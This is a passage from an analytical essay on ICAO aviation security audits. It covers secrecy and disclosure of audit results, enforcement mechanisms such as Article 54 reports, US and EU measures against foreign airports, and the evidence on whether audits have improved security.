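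That incentive appears to work. From 2022 to 2024, ICAO identified ten Significant Security Concerns, and states mitigated another 17 preliminary ones before ICAO posted them for other governments to see. Some of these remedies may have been temporary, because a state can avoid disclosure by reducing the risk without removing its cause. For example, an airport with a broken scanner could search bags by hand until the deadline passed, although a later audit might find the scanner still broken.

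States are much slower to resolve concerns once ICAO has posted them. They resolved only four from 2022 to 2024, and at the end of 2024, 24 remained unresolved in 11 states. Since ICAO identified ten new concerns in those three years, at least 14 of the 24 must have been open for three years or more. Such long delays are hard to reconcile with the idea that these concerns pose an immediate risk. Perhaps other governments have protected their own flights with extra checks, or the states have made improvements that do not yet satisfy ICAO. If neither is true, passengers have been exposed to a serious danger for years.

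At the end of 2020, eight states had 19 unresolved concerns between them. The number of concerns depends partly on how many airports the auditors visit, so the increase since then does not prove that security has become worse. The pandemic limited ICAO to three on-site audits in 2020, in which it found five concerns, and it would probably have found more with more visits.

The number has probably risen again. ICAO's *2024 Annual Report of the Council to the Assembly* records five new concerns in 2024 and none resolved. In 2025 ICAO identified eight more and states resolved three, according to its *Annual Report of the Council to the Assembly 2025*. If ICAO counted these the same way as before, 29 were unresolved at the end of 2025. The 2025 report does not give a total or the number of states affected.

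### Why safety results are public

ICAO's 2025 report to its Assembly names the six states that had unresolved significant safety concerns at the end of 2024: Bhutan, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Ecuador, Liberia, Russia and Zimbabwe. For security, it gives only the number of states, 11. ICAO's annual report for 2024 says that the nine safety concerns involved aircraft operations, airworthiness and air navigation services, but it does not identify which controls had failed in the security cases.

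Safety audit results were once closed to the public too, unless the state concerned released them, although ICAO sent other governments a summary of each audit. In November 2004 the Air Navigation Commission, a technical body of ICAO, rejected a proposal to name publicly 36 states that had made little progress in correcting their safety deficiencies (Rosenkrans, *Leading a Quest for Transparency*, 2007). Less than two years later, the heads of the world's civil aviation authorities agreed to public disclosure. They had strong reservations about how people would interpret the results, but some states were still making too little progress. By the end of 2006, 87 of 189 member states had agreed to let ICAO post excerpts from their audits, and release of the current summaries was to become compulsory in March 2008.

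AeroSafety World (2008), the Flight Safety Foundation's magazine, reported that all member states had consented by the middle of that year. But each state could publish either a full final report, which averaged 152 pages, or a one-page chart that scored each critical element from 1 to 10. Of the 28 states whose results were online by July 2008, 14 had published the report and 14 only the chart. Another 47 had chosen the chart alone, including Australia, France and the United Kingdom, which had all published fuller reports in the previous cycle. The requirement to publish may have encouraged some states to release less detail than before.

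Even from the safety chart, the public could learn more about a country's safety than ICAO now discloses about any country's security. Governments also see more about safety. By 2007 they could read one another's full confidential safety reports on a secure website, but on security they still receive only the charts and the notices of unresolved concerns.

The safety concerns also seem to get resolved sooner. Of the nine open at the end of 2024, eight dated from 2022 or later and one from 2018, while at least 14 of the 24 security concerns dated from before 2022. Publicity may be part of the reason, since a government named on a short public list has to answer questions about it at home. But the comparison involves few cases and different kinds of problem, and some of the older security concerns may be in countries where war or terrorism makes both corrective work and ICAO's validation missions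 difficult.

### The arguments for secrecy and publicity

The main argument for secrecy is that a security report, unlike a safety report, can help an attacker. A full report could give attackers much of the information they would otherwise have to gather themselves. This argument has no good answer while the security gaps remain open, and few advocates of transparency would want ICAO to publish such a report.

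It is harder to decide whether ICAO should publicly name the states with unresolved Significant Security Concerns. An attacker who had the names would know that at least one critical control was failing somewhere in each of 11 countries, and could start looking for it. Any of the 193 governments that already have access to the names could leak them. But most would-be attackers probably have no contact in a civil aviation ministry, so even imperfect secrecy makes their work harder.

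The argument is weakest for the overall scores. A sustainability score of 60 per cent does not identify an airport or a type of weapon that would get through, and an attacker could often guess a similar score from general knowledge of the country. The eight separate scores would reveal a little more, particularly if the one for quality control were very low, but they still would not show an attacker where to strike.

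Secrecy may also make states more willing to cooperate, because officials who feared bad headlines might refuse an audit, hide problems or keep postponing the visit. The safety programme gives some reason to doubt this. States kept accepting safety audits after the results became public. They also postpone safety audits less often than security audits, although ICAO's stricter rules on postponing safety audits may explain part of the difference.

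The argument for publishing audit reports is that the officials who receive them often lack the power to act on them. Rosenkrans noticed in the published safety excerpts that several states had left deficiencies uncorrected because a ministry or the national legislature had not approved the necessary laws, staff or money. In such cases, the aviation authority already knows what a confidential report would contain, but a public report also reaches members of parliament, journalists and voters, who can ask the finance ministry why the country has so few inspectors. The directors general who opened the safety audits to the public also treated citizens as having a legitimate interest in the results.

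Airlines could use the information by adding their own guards or searches at a weak airport. Their governments may warn them privately, but an airline from a country with an inattentive government might hear nothing. Passengers would probably benefit least, because many have only one convenient airport and they cannot judge from a national score whether their own flight is at risk.

Defenders of the present policy can reply that it already informs those with the most influence. Other governments can demand extra security on flights to their territory or refuse the flights altogether, which should worry a minister more than a critical newspaper article. This argument is persuasive for states that respond to a concern within the deadline, but less so for concerns that have been open for three years or more, because other governments have been able to see them all that time without getting them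 corrected. Publicity might also fail if the state cannot afford to correct the problem.

Secrecy also hinders work inside ICAO, because the experts who write the Standards need to know why states fail to meet them. ICAO's staff had to produce an anonymised, confidential analysis just to explore how to share the root causes of confirmed concerns with other bodies of the Aviation Security Panel.

ICAO could publish more without giving attackers much help. For example, it could report whether each state accepted its audit on the planned date and submitted its corrective action plan on time. It could also disclose Significant Security Concerns after states had resolved them, along with how many months each took to resolve. An attacker would gain little from knowing that a ministry had filed a plan six months late, but voters could reasonably ask why. Whether to publish the overall scores is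 harder to decide, though the case for keeping them secret looks much weaker than the case for protecting the full reports.

### States that publish their own results

The confidentiality rule restricts what ICAO releases, but governments can announce their own results and tend to do so when the results are good.

In June 2025 Oman announced scores of 94.4 per cent for sustainability and 100 per cent for border formalities under Annex 9. Its Civil Aviation Authority did not give the score for compliance with Annex 17, the main subject of the audit, but said the results placed Oman third in the Middle East and "fourth among G20 countries", although Oman is not a member of the G20. Kazakhstan's Civil Aviation Authority has reported that the country's implementation of aviation security rose from 62 to 95.7 per cent, enough to put it in the world's top 20.

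Thailand's announcement contained no scores. According to The Nation's *ICAO audit shows strong improvement in Thailand's aviation security standards* (2025), the auditors told officials at the closing session that they had found significant improvements. The article appeared on 19 November, the day after the audit ended, when ICAO's written report could still have been two months away. Improvement also reveals little about the level a country has reached, since a country can improve significantly and still have poor security.

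ICAO publicly praises states by name for improving their security but does not publicly name those with unresolved concerns. At its 2025 Assembly, it presented certificates to countries for progress in safety or security oversight (Bielby, 2025, *ICAO acknowledges progress in safety and security practices in 14 countries*).

The scores in these announcements are probably accurate. Every other government can check a state's scores on the secure website, so inventing one would be risky. Leaving out an embarrassing score is much safer, because the public cannot see what is missing and foreign governments have little reason to point it out.

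Governments' own announcements give far too favourable an impression of the world's airports. Oman and Kazakhstan both reported scores of about 95 per cent, whereas the global average is 72 per cent and only 87 of the 188 audited states score above 75 per cent. Bad results do sometimes become public, as Nigeria's did in 2024.

Selective publication could eventually undermine the secrecy that lets states choose what to reveal. If nearly every state with a high score announced it, people could reasonably suspect the rest of having low ones. At present, a state's silence is weak evidence of a low score, because a government with a good score may keep quiet out of caution or see no benefit in announcing it.

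## What happens to a state that does not comply

A state that does badly in a security audit faces no automatic penalty. ICAO cannot fine a government or close an airport. It can offer help, and its governing bodies can put pressure on the state. Other governments decide whether to keep out the state's flights and cargo.

### Help for states that lack money and staff

In its 2007 paper to ICAO's Assembly, the United States wrote of states that "cannot or will not" correct their deficiencies. Many clearly cannot, at least without help. ICAO reported in 2025 that 41 per cent of audited states had no effective training programme for their security inspectors, and that 46 per cent had not given inspectors detailed procedures or checklists. Staffing may be one reason. In the safety audits, more than 45 per cent of states could not show that their aviation or accident investigation authorities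 could recruit and keep enough qualified technical staff. A trained inspector can often earn more at an airline, so a poor government may lose inspectors after paying to train them.

ICAO responds mainly through its Implementation Support and Development – Security Programme, which offers quick remedial help and longer-term assistance. ICAO uses audit results to decide what a state needs, and supports a network of training centres for security staff. How much it can do depends largely on donors. The resolution submitted to the Assembly in 2025 urges members to contribute money, training and technology, and acknowledges that some developing countries still struggle despite the assistance they have received (ICAO).

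One criterion for receiving help is that a state has consistently carried out its corrective action plans, according to *Enhancing the Enforcement Powers of ICAO in Aviation Safety and Security* (Aquilina, 2024). Donors want their money used well, but a ministry with two overworked officials may fall behind on its plan for the same reason that it needs help.

It is often hard to tell whether a state is unable or unwilling to comply. A government that says it has no money for scanners may have chosen to spend the money on something else. Its record on inexpensive tasks is better evidence. These include accepting an audit on the planned date and giving inspectors the legal power to enter a cargo warehouse. A government that has turned down help and still does neither is probably unwilling.

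The difference matters because penalties work only on states able to respond. Paul Stephen Dempsey, an air law professor whom Aquilina cites, argued in 2004 that economic coercion cannot make a state correct deficiencies if the state lacks the resources. Coercion could make matters worse, since a flight ban would reduce the airport fees that might have paid for better screening.

### Pressure within ICAO

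By 2007, ICAO had set up the Audit Results Review Board, made up of senior staff, to handle its most persistent cases. The board reviewed a state's safety and security records together and, before any referral to the Council, tried to get the state to act by raising its profile within ICAO.

In December 2011 the Secretary General established a similar body with a wider remit, described in ICAO's *Monitoring and Assistance Review Board (MARB)*. The Secretary General chairs it, and its members include the heads of the bureaux responsible for air navigation, air transport and technical cooperation. It deals with states that have significant safety or security concerns, do not take part in audits, or do not carry out their corrective action plans. ICAO had referred 18 states to it by about the end of 2013. The board coordinates auditing with assistance, which is useful when one part of ICAO is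 criticising a state that another is trying to help, but it cannot itself impose penalties.

The Council's main formal weapon is its duty to report infractions to member states under Article 54(j), which also covers any failure to carry out the Council's own recommendations or decisions. Aquilina describes how a bad audit could lead to such a report:

1. The Secretary General works with the state to correct the shortcomings and offers assistance.
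2. If the state will not cooperate, or the assistance does not work, the Secretary General takes the case to the Council.
3. The state may take part in the Council's discussion, but has no vote.
4. The Council recommends that the state remedy the shortcomings by a deadline.
5. If the state fails to do so, the Secretary General reports the shortcomings to all member states.

ICAO wrote this procedure in 2005 for its safety standards, although Aquilina treats it as covering security audits too. Even at the end of the procedure, the only penalty is a report, and the harm it does depends on how other governments respond.

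Huang found that the Council had never used Article 54(j). It had sometimes declared, without invoking the article, that a state had broken the Convention, as it did after the Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner in 1983. According to ICAO's *Infractions of the Convention on International Civil Aviation* (2022), the Council agreed in 1999 that it could act under Article 54(j), or under Article 54(k), which covers reports to the Assembly, only where "important considerations" were at issue.

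The ICAO Council can report a state's infraction to the Assembly under Article 54(k) of the Chicago Convention, as it did with Belarus. On 23 May 2021, a Ryanair flight from Athens to Vilnius diverted to Minsk after its crew received a bomb threat, and the Belarusian authorities arrested an opposition journalist who was on board. ICAO's investigators established that the threat was deliberately false and that senior Belarusian officials were involved. In July 2022, the Council concluded that the Belarusian government had committed an act of unlawful interference. It sent the findings to every member state and reported the infraction to the Assembly, which condemned Belarus that autumn.

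Article 54(k) applies when a state has failed to act "within a reasonable time" after notice. The Council gave Belarus formal notice on 12 August 2022, and its paper to the Assembly is dated 31 August, so the reasonable time in this case was less than three weeks. More time would probably have made no difference, because as of June 2025 the Council had still not heard of any corrective action by Belarus, according to ICAO's *Infraction of the Convention on International Civil Aviation* (2025).

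The Council came closer to using Article 54(j) against Russia, which had registered aircraft that were still registered in another country. According to Uniting Aviation's *The ICAO Council reviews dual registration of commercial aircraft by Russian Federation*, the Council asked the Secretary General in June 2022 to report the infractions to all states under that article if Russia did not urgently remedy them. But the dispute was about aircraft registration and the violation of Ukraine's airspace, and had little to do with Annex 17.

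Neither case began with an audit. The Council has reported a security matter to the Assembly under Article 54(k), but there is no public sign that it has used either provision against a state for failing a security audit. One likely reason is that reporting an "infraction" means accusing a government of breaking the law, which seems harsh if the government just has too few inspectors. The Council's members are audited too, and may not want to set a precedent. And since 2010 ICAO has been able to tell governments about a Significant Security Concern without calling it an infraction. Dempsey thought that ICAO violated Article 54(j) by keeping audit concerns from other states, but he wrote before that procedure existed.

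The Convention provides stronger penalties for a state that loses a dispute before the Council under Article 84. If the state ignores the final decision, after any appeal, the Assembly must suspend that state's vote. If an airline ignores such a decision, all member states must bar it from their airspace. According to Aquilina, who relies on Huang, no state had brought such a case over another's failure to meet the Standards. A government worried about a foreign airport can usually protect its flights faster by dealing directly with the other government, and a formal case would antagonize that government.

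Aquilina therefore proposes letting the Secretary General bring these cases after an audit. This would remove the need for a willing complainant, but it would require a treaty amendment, which could take years to come into force. The Council is also poorly suited to deciding them because its members are governments with political interests, and in 2020 the International Court of Justice had to advise it to give reasons for its decisions. As an alternative, Aquilina suggests an independent judicial body, which would be fairer but even harder to get governments to accept.

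### Security clauses in air service agreements

Most scheduled international flights depend on an agreement between two governments about which routes their airlines may fly. In June 1986 the ICAO Council adopted a model security clause for these agreements, and the Assembly still urges states to include one. Under a typical clause, each government promises the other that it will follow ICAO's security provisions, help during a hijacking or similar incident, and consider sympathetically any request for special protection against a particular threat.

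Some agreements add a penalty. Under the United States' model "open skies" agreement, a government with reasonable grounds to believe that its partner has departed from the security clause can demand immediate consultations. If the two governments do not reach a satisfactory agreement within 15 days, the government that demanded the consultations may revoke or restrict the operating permission of the partner's airlines. It can act sooner in an emergency.

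A clause of this kind in a bilateral agreement gives Annex 17 a remedy that the Chicago Convention lacks. A government can invoke it on reasonable grounds of its own, without a Council vote or an ICAO audit. It may also be able to complain that its partner does not meet a Standard even if the partner has lawfully notified ICAO of a difference, because the obligation under the bilateral agreement is separate. In practice, the threat of suspension is probably more useful than suspension itself, which would also strand the complaining country's passengers and invite retaliation against its airlines.

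### American assessments of foreign airports

The United States assesses security at foreign airports even when it has no dispute with the state concerned. In 1985, after hijackers seized a TWA airliner that had taken off from Athens, Congress passed a law on the security of foreign airports. The law, now section 44907 of title 49 of the United States Code, requires the Secretary of Homeland Security to periodically assess the airports from which airlines serve the United States, and others that pose a high risk to international travel. The assessments must use at least the Standards and appropriate Recommended Practices of Annex 17.

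Inspectors from the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) carry out the assessments. Like ICAO's auditors, they need the host government's permission to visit, but a government that refused would put its flights to the United States at risk. If the Secretary decides that an airport's security is not effective, the department must notify the foreign government and recommend how to fix the problem. It may eventually have to warn the public, and it can also restrict flights.

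The Department of Homeland Security's *Failure to Maintain and Carry Out Effective Security Measures* (2018), a notice about Manila's Ninoy Aquino International Airport, sets out how the department and airlines had to warn the public. The department had to name the airport in the Federal Register (the US government's official journal), tell the news media, and display the notice prominently at American airports with regular scheduled flights. Airlines had to give a written warning to everyone who bought a ticket between the United States and Manila. The notice did not reveal which security measures had failed, so it was of limited use to an attacker.

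The notice took effect on 26 December 2018, and flights continued. The Philippine authorities had to publish an updated security plan for the airport and adopt new screening procedures and equipment, according to BusinessWorld's *US lifts security advisory on NAIA*. The TSA helped them, according to Manila Bulletin's *DOT welcomes lifting of US Homeland Security notice at NAIA* (2019). The United States withdrew the notice on 8 August 2019, after 225 days. The Philippine tourism department welcomed the decision as good for its efforts to attract more visitors, which suggests why the government had wanted the notice lifted.

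Public notices are rare compared with the deficiencies that inspectors find. The TSA assessed 128 foreign airports in the 2005 fiscal year, according to a 2007 report on the programme by the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. About 36 per cent met all the standards, and about 64 per cent, or some 82 airports, failed at least one. The Secretary issued public notices about two. One failed standard may be a minor matter, and the TSA can often get a problem corrected by talking to the airport, but the difference between some 82 failures and two notices also shows how much discretion American officials have.

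### European rules for incoming cargo

The European Union's cargo rules apply to the airline rather than to the foreign government. The European Commission adopted them in August 2011, ten months after the printer bombs from Yemen were found. Since February 2012 an airline has generally needed to be designated an ACC3 ("air cargo or mail carrier operating into the Union from a third country airport") to fly cargo or mail into the EU from an airport outside it. Some countries are exempt because the EU accepts their security as good enough.

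At first an airline could get the designation by submitting its security programme and a signed declaration. Since July 2014 it has normally also needed a visit from an independent validator approved under EU rules, who checks how it protects and screens cargo at the foreign airport. Each designation covers one airline's cargo flights to Europe from one airport and lasts up to five years. Freight forwarders and exporters abroad can be validated in a similar way, so airlines can accept their goods as already secure.

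These rules can protect Europe from weak security in another state even if that state does not improve. A well-run airline can secure its own cargo at a badly regulated airport and keep flying. This is fairer to exporters than a ban on the whole country, but it also reduces the pressure on the government to improve. The country's most important exporters may get their goods to Europe safely while its inspectors remain as few and as badly trained as before.

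### Resolution 2309

The UN Security Council has stronger powers than ICAO or any single government, because it can order all UN members to impose sanctions in response to a threat to peace. It did not use these powers in Resolution 2309, its first resolution devoted to terrorist threats to civil aviation, which it adopted unanimously in September 2016. The resolution affirms that states are responsible for protecting air services in their territory against terrorism. It calls on them to apply effective measures on the ground and to deal urgently with weaknesses found in ICAO's audits, and it urges those that can to help others with training and equipment.

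The resolution adds no penalty for a state that ignores it. But it brought aviation security to the attention of foreign ministries, which usually have more influence than an aviation regulator, and it connected ICAO's work with the UN's counter-terrorism visits. The resolution that ICAO's Executive Committee approved in 2025 directs the Secretary General to help the UN's Counter-Terrorism Executive Directorate with those visits, which assess what countries still need to do. A country that has neglected its ICAO audit may therefore receive the same criticism from a second body.

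### Whether access to rich markets does the enforcing

These measures might suggest that the United States and the EU enforce Annex 17, while ICAO only writes it. The Manila case is good evidence for this, because the Philippines satisfied the United States in less than eight months, whereas many Significant Security Concerns have stayed on ICAO's list for years. Aquilina also stresses that bad publicity does immediate commercial damage to airlines and the tourism industry.

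However, Manila was a favourable case. The Philippines has close ties with the United States and many citizens who travel there, and it received American help along with the warning. Lagos was a much less favourable case. In 1993 the United States suspended flights to and from the city over its airport's security, and it did not lift the suspension for more than six years, by which time Nigeria had moved from military to civilian rule. Losing access to a rich market hurt travellers and airlines, but for years it did not bring the airport's security up to an acceptable standard.

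Belarus is an even clearer case of pressure failing to make a state comply. After the Ryanair diversion, EU airlines stopped flying over the country and the EU barred Belarusian carriers from its airspace, according to Pozirk's *Belarus slams Ryanair flight diversion report at UN Security Council*. Four years later, the Council was still waiting for Belarus to act. A government that deliberately endangers an aircraft has already decided that something else matters more than its air links. The restrictions did protect European travellers, which was reason enough to impose them.

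The claim also underrates ICAO's contribution. American inspectors use ICAO's Standards, so a government that prepares for either an ICAO audit or an American assessment is largely prepared for the other. ICAO's own deadlines also seem to have some effect, since states often deal with a security concern before ICAO discloses it to other governments. Much of this may be because states fear how those governments would react, but the governments would need ICAO's information to react at all, unless they sent their own inspectors.

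Market access can also be a reward. In *ICAO's evolving framework on aviation security*, Lefoyer (2025), ICAO's deputy director for aviation security and facilitation, stresses the value of one-stop security for connecting passengers. An airport competing for transfer traffic has a commercial reason to want other countries to accept its checks, and its government must keep security controls good enough for those countries to trust. The reward is worth little to a country with very few connecting flights.

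Access to rich markets is the strongest pressure to comply for states that want that access and are able to improve. Help matters more for states that lack inspectors and money.

### Large states and isolated states

Market pressure is weakest against a country too important to exclude. If American or Chinese airports fell badly short of Annex 17, few governments could suspend flights to them without serious economic harm, and many would fear retaliation. Both countries accepted ICAO audits in 2023, but the results are not public, and no foreign government could easily take the action against Los Angeles that the United States took against Manila. Large states comply mainly because an attack would kill their own citizens. That gives them a strong reason to screen baggage but a weaker one to follow rules that mainly protect other countries.

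Other members can still deny status to a large state. ch-aviation's *Russia loses ICAO governing council re-election bid* reports that Russia lost its Council seat in 2022, when it won 80 votes and needed 86. The United States and the EU had already closed their airspace to Russian airlines, so even a very large country can lose access to rich markets. But these measures were a response to the invasion of Ukraine, and governments are unlikely to go so far over poor cargo screening. The measures did not make Russia comply either. ICAO's *Condemnation of Russian Federation* (2023) reports the Assembly's finding that Russia had failed to take appropriate action within a reasonable time.

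States with few international flights have little to lose, and North Korea is an extreme example. North Korea and Russia both kept interfering with satellite navigation despite the Council's repeated concerns, so Russia's size had much the same result as North Korea's isolation. In 2025 the Assembly condemned both states and deplored the recurring incidents (ICAO).

Most countries with little air traffic are poor or small rather than hostile, and foreign inspectors may seldom visit them. American law concentrates on airports with flights to the United States, and ICAO's risk formula also gives a low score to a quiet country with few flights. Other governments protect themselves mainly by screening passengers again at the connecting airport. This is a cheap and sensible defence for the larger country, but it does not protect passengers on the first flight, who are often citizens of the state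 with the weak airport.

### Whether common standards restrain powerful states

The American and European measures let powerful states judge weaker ones. The Philippines could legally inspect American airports and warn its citizens about them, but the warning would do Los Angeles little harm. A government could also be lenient towards an ally and strict towards a rival, or use a security complaint to protect its airlines from competition. American officials have wide discretion to do this because many airports fail at least one standard and the officials choose which few to name.

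Defenders of the system can reply that powerful states do not invent the rules they apply. The Philippines belongs to ICAO and had the same opportunity as other members to comment on Annex 17. American law requires the Secretary to use the annex as a minimum standard and to tell the foreign government what it must do. ICAO's Assembly asks any state that wants extra security on incoming flights to take full account of the measures already in place and to accept them as equivalent where appropriate. Without common standards, a small country might face different demands from every large one.

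This reply is right about the rules but less convincing about the verdicts, because Annex 17 requires "appropriate" screening and the inspector has to decide what is appropriate. The foreign government cannot easily prove a verdict wrong in public, since both sides' evidence is confidential. It could show the Americans a favourable ICAO audit report, which they might find awkward to dismiss, but they are not legally obliged to accept it. The EU relies even less on ICAO, since it sends its own approved validators to check cargo against European requirements.

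Common standards restrain powerful states mainly by limiting the complaints they can plausibly make. The United States can criticise an airport for failing to screen baggage, but it would struggle to present a dispute over landing fees as a breach of Annex 17. A government that believed another state had abused the rules against it could take the case to the ICAO Council under Article 84, but it would risk a quarrel with a country whose market it needs.

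## Whether the audits have improved security

ICAO audits states, and other governments press them to comply, to make it harder for attackers to get a weapon or bomb onto an aircraft. This works only if audits lead states to follow more of Annex 17 and if following it makes their airports harder to attack. There is some public evidence that compliance rose, especially after the first audits. There is much less evidence on whether airports became more secure, and almost none on whether the audits have prevented attacks.

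### Compliance after the first audits

The best evidence that audits improved states' compliance comes from ICAO's follow-up visits between 2005 and 2009, which allow a comparison of the same state at two dates. According to the paper that the United States submitted to ICAO in 2007, average implementation of the Annex 17 Standards in the visited states had "increased significantly". ICAO reached a similar conclusion after all 172 visits, but added that states still had substantial work to do. Neither account gives the size of the increase.

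The rise was probably smaller across all states than in those visited, because ICAO did not visit some of the states that had done least about their first audit. ICAO's regional offices made most of the visits, and they may have been more generous than the original auditors because their job was to support the state as well as to check its corrections.

Even so, the audits probably caused much of the improvement. The visitors were checking whether states had carried out plans that responded to the auditors' recommendations. It seems unlikely that so many governments would have corrected those particular deficiencies within two years if nobody had pointed them out, though many would have spent more on security after 2001 anyway.

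ICAO reported that improvement varied between regions and often between states in the same region. The few states that had made little or no progress by 2007 probably had weak aviation authorities, since most of them were failing on safety too. A second audit of these states would mainly have found the same problems.

### Why the global average has hardly moved

At the end of the second audit cycle in 2013, ICAO found that quality control was the weakest of the eight critical elements of state oversight. It was also worried about certification, technical guidance, and the resolution of security concerns. At the end of 2024, quality control was still the weakest element, followed by the resolution of security concerns and certification.

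The table compares the global averages in ICAO (2022) with those in ICAO (2025). The figures for elements 1 to 5 are derived from the other figures.

| Global average, per cent | End of 2021 | End of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Sustainability indicator (all eight elements) | 71.86 | 72.01 |
| Elements 1 to 5 (laws, programmes, authority, training, guidance) | 79.2 | 78.7 |
| Element 6, certification and approval | 63.53 | 64.62 |
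| Element 7, quality control | 53.21 | 55.60 |
| Element 8, resolution of security concerns | 62.00 | 62.41 |
| Compliance with Annex 17 | 66.85 | 70.65 |

The compliance scores rose by almost four points, but they cannot be compared because ICAO changed its method between the two dates. The sustainability indicator, which allows a fairer comparison, rose by only 0.15 points in three years. Quality control improved by more than two points, which is encouraging because it was the weakest element, but the average for the first five elements fell slightly.

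A flat average may hide some progress, because a state that got the same score on the questions ICAO revised after Amendment 18 may have met a stricter test. ICAO could settle this by publishing the average for only the questions it did not change between the two dates.

The comparison also depends on which states ICAO audited and when. For the 2021 average, ICAO combined 159 audits under continuous monitoring with second-cycle results for states it had not audited since. Some of those second-cycle results were more than ten years old. When ICAO audits one of these states again, the average can change because of something that happened years earlier. During the pandemic, ICAO also used limited document-based audits more often, for selected states that had made significant progress with their corrective action plans. Fifteen of its 17 audits in 2021 were based on documents. If ICAO re-audits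 improving states sooner than others, the average will look better than it should.

Large changes in individual states can also cancel out in the average. In the safety audits ICAO carried out from 2022 to 2024, 25 scores rose by an average of 11.16 points and 17 fell by an average of 16.98, leaving an average change of about minus 0.2 points. The same may be happening in security audits. Guyana's overall score rose from 62.90 per cent in 2016 to 80.12 per cent in 2025, according to Guyana Chronicle's *Guyana surpasses global standards in ICAO Aviation Security Audit*, while Nigerian Flight Deck reported that Nigeria's sustainability score fell by 25 points between 2015 and 2024. If such falls are common, ICAO has more difficulty getting states to maintain improvements than getting them to improve in the first place.

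Most states still lack some of the basics of aviation security. ICAO found that 73 per cent of audited states had rules or programmes that did not fully reflect the Standards or did not give enough guidance to apply them consistently. About 61 per cent had no proper method of risk assessment for adjusting their security measures, although many decisions under Annex 17 are meant to be based on risk. In 53 per cent, airports did not hold regular exercises to test their plans for responding to an attack.

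Training shows small signs of progress. In 2022 ICAO reported that almost half of audited states had national training programmes that lacked sufficient detail, and by the end of 2024 the share had fallen to almost 40 per cent. The share of states that had not ensured that all screeners were certified barely changed, from "about half" to about 48 per cent.

### The targets for 2027, 2030 and 2033

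ICAO's *Global Aviation Security Plan* (2024) sets milestones for the share of states with at least 75 per cent effective implementation: 65 per cent of states by 2027, 80 per cent by 2030 and all of them by 2033. The Assembly endorsed the plan in October 2025, according to ICAO (2025), but the milestones are not binding.

ICAO's first milestone requires 65 per cent of the 193 states, or 126, to be above 75 per cent. That is 39 more than the 87 that were above it at the end of 2024. The second milestone requires 155 states.

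The web page for ICAO's *Global Aviation Security Plan* gives the share in September 2025 as 46 per cent, compared with 45 per cent at the end of 2024. One or two more states may have passed the threshold. It is also possible that none had and that ICAO calculated the percentages from different totals, since 87 states are 45 per cent of its 193 members but 46 per cent of the 188 it had audited. ICAO's annual report for 2025 records 28 security audits and a new task force to improve the programme, but gives no global average.

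The first milestone now looks out of reach. A state's score normally changes only when ICAO audits it, and at 28 audits a year ICAO would complete 56 in 2026 and 2027. To add almost 40 states to those above 75 per cent, about two-thirds of those audits would have to lift a state over that threshold, and no state could fall back below it. But ICAO also has to audit states that are already above the threshold. It could use more document-based audits to record improvements sooner.

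The final milestone conflicts with ICAO's audit timetable. ICAO leaves ten years between audits of the least risky states, so one that scored 70 per cent in 2024 might not be audited again until 2034. To meet the milestone, ICAO would also have to audit the five states it had still not audited at the end of 2024. Even if every state reached 75 per cent, many would still fail a good number of the audit questions, whereas the plan's stated goal is full implementation everywhere.

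### Whether airports have become harder to attack

The most direct evidence that audits improve security in practice is that states dealt with 17 preliminary Significant Security Concerns from 2022 to 2024 before ICAO disclosed them. It is unlikely that so many governments would have acted in the month of their audit without it.

The published figures are less reassuring for ordinary security work. At the end of 2021, average compliance was only about 45 per cent for both access control and the screening of passengers and their cabin bags. At the end of 2024, 61 per cent of audited states had still not set minimum detection settings for their screening equipment. Without such a setting, a scanner may work as its operator intends and still miss enough explosive to destroy an aircraft. About 36 per cent of states did not consistently protect cargo between the security checks and departure.

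States can also score well in audits and still get poor results. Compliance with the Standards on reporting attacks and exchanging information averaged more than 80 per cent at the end of 2021. Yet ICAO complains in its 2024 plan that states report too few attacks, report them late or fail to report them at all. Both can be true, because most states have no attack to report in a given year and auditors can check only whether the arrangements exist.

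Covert tests would be better evidence, but governments rarely publish the results. In June 2015 ABC News reported leaked results from the United States, where undercover investigators from the Department of Homeland Security had got mock explosives or banned weapons past screeners in 67 of 70 tests. The United States had been one of the strongest supporters of ICAO's audits and had far more money and inspectors than most countries. The results show that even a rich country with well-developed oversight can have checkpoints that fail most covert tests. They do not show that the audits are useless, since the Americans discovered the problem through the kind of internal testing that ICAO wants every state to do.

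### What studies of hijacking show

Researchers have found good evidence that screening reduces hijacking. The United States made screening compulsory for all airline passengers in January 1973. In *An Economic Study of U.S. Aircraft Hijacking, 1961–1976* (1978), the economist William Landes estimated from the pattern of earlier hijackings that there would have been 41 to 67 more hijackings from 1973 to 1976 if the government had not introduced screening and hijackers' chances of being caught had stayed at their 1972 level. There were actually 11.

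In *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (1993), Walter Enders and Todd Sandler used a statistical model to track several kinds of international terrorist attack by quarter from 1968 to 1988 and see whether a fall in one coincided with a rise in another. Metal detectors at airports reduced hijackings, but terrorists took hostages in other ways more often. Airline passengers were safer, though the public as a whole benefited less than the fall in hijackings suggests.

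*Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings* (Dugan, LaFree and Piquero, 2005) used records of 1,101 attempted hijackings worldwide between 1931 and 2003 to examine how the time between attempts changed after governments introduced new measures. Attempts became less likely after metal detectors and police were introduced at checkpoints. However, the measures studied significantly reduced only hijackings by people who were not terrorists. This matters for Annex 17 because most of its recent amendments are aimed at terrorists, who may be willing to die and may spend months looking for a way around a checkpoint.

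All three studies test security measures, not audits. American screening began 14 months before the Council adopted Annex 17 and almost 30 years before ICAO's first security audit, so neither the Annex nor the audits can explain the fall in hijackings that followed the start of screening. The studies do support part of the case for auditing, since hijackings from a state would probably become less likely if an audit led it to start screening passengers properly. But nearly all states already had some form of screening by 2002. An audit is more likely to lead to better inspection records, clearer procedures and retrained staff, and the studies don't estimate how many attacks those changes prevent.

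### The bombing over Sinai

On 31 October 2015, a bomb destroyed a Russian Metrojet airliner over Sinai as it flew from the Egyptian resort of Sharm el-Sheikh to St Petersburg. ICAO had been auditing states for almost 13 years, and had very probably audited Egypt, since its first cycle covered nearly every member. A critic could fairly question the audits' value if a bomb could still get onto a flight from a busy international airport.

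The answer depends on what ICAO had found, which is secret. If auditors had reported a weakness at Sharm el-Sheikh and Egypt had left it uncorrected, the audit worked but the later pressure on Egypt to fix the problem failed. If they had visited only Cairo, the audit covered too few airports. Reuters reported in January 2016 that investigators suspected an airline mechanic of planting the bomb, which the airline denied. If an insider with a valid pass planted it, the airport might have met most of the Standards, which would mean the Standards were too weak. Each explanation calls for a different remedy, and outsiders cannot tell which is right.

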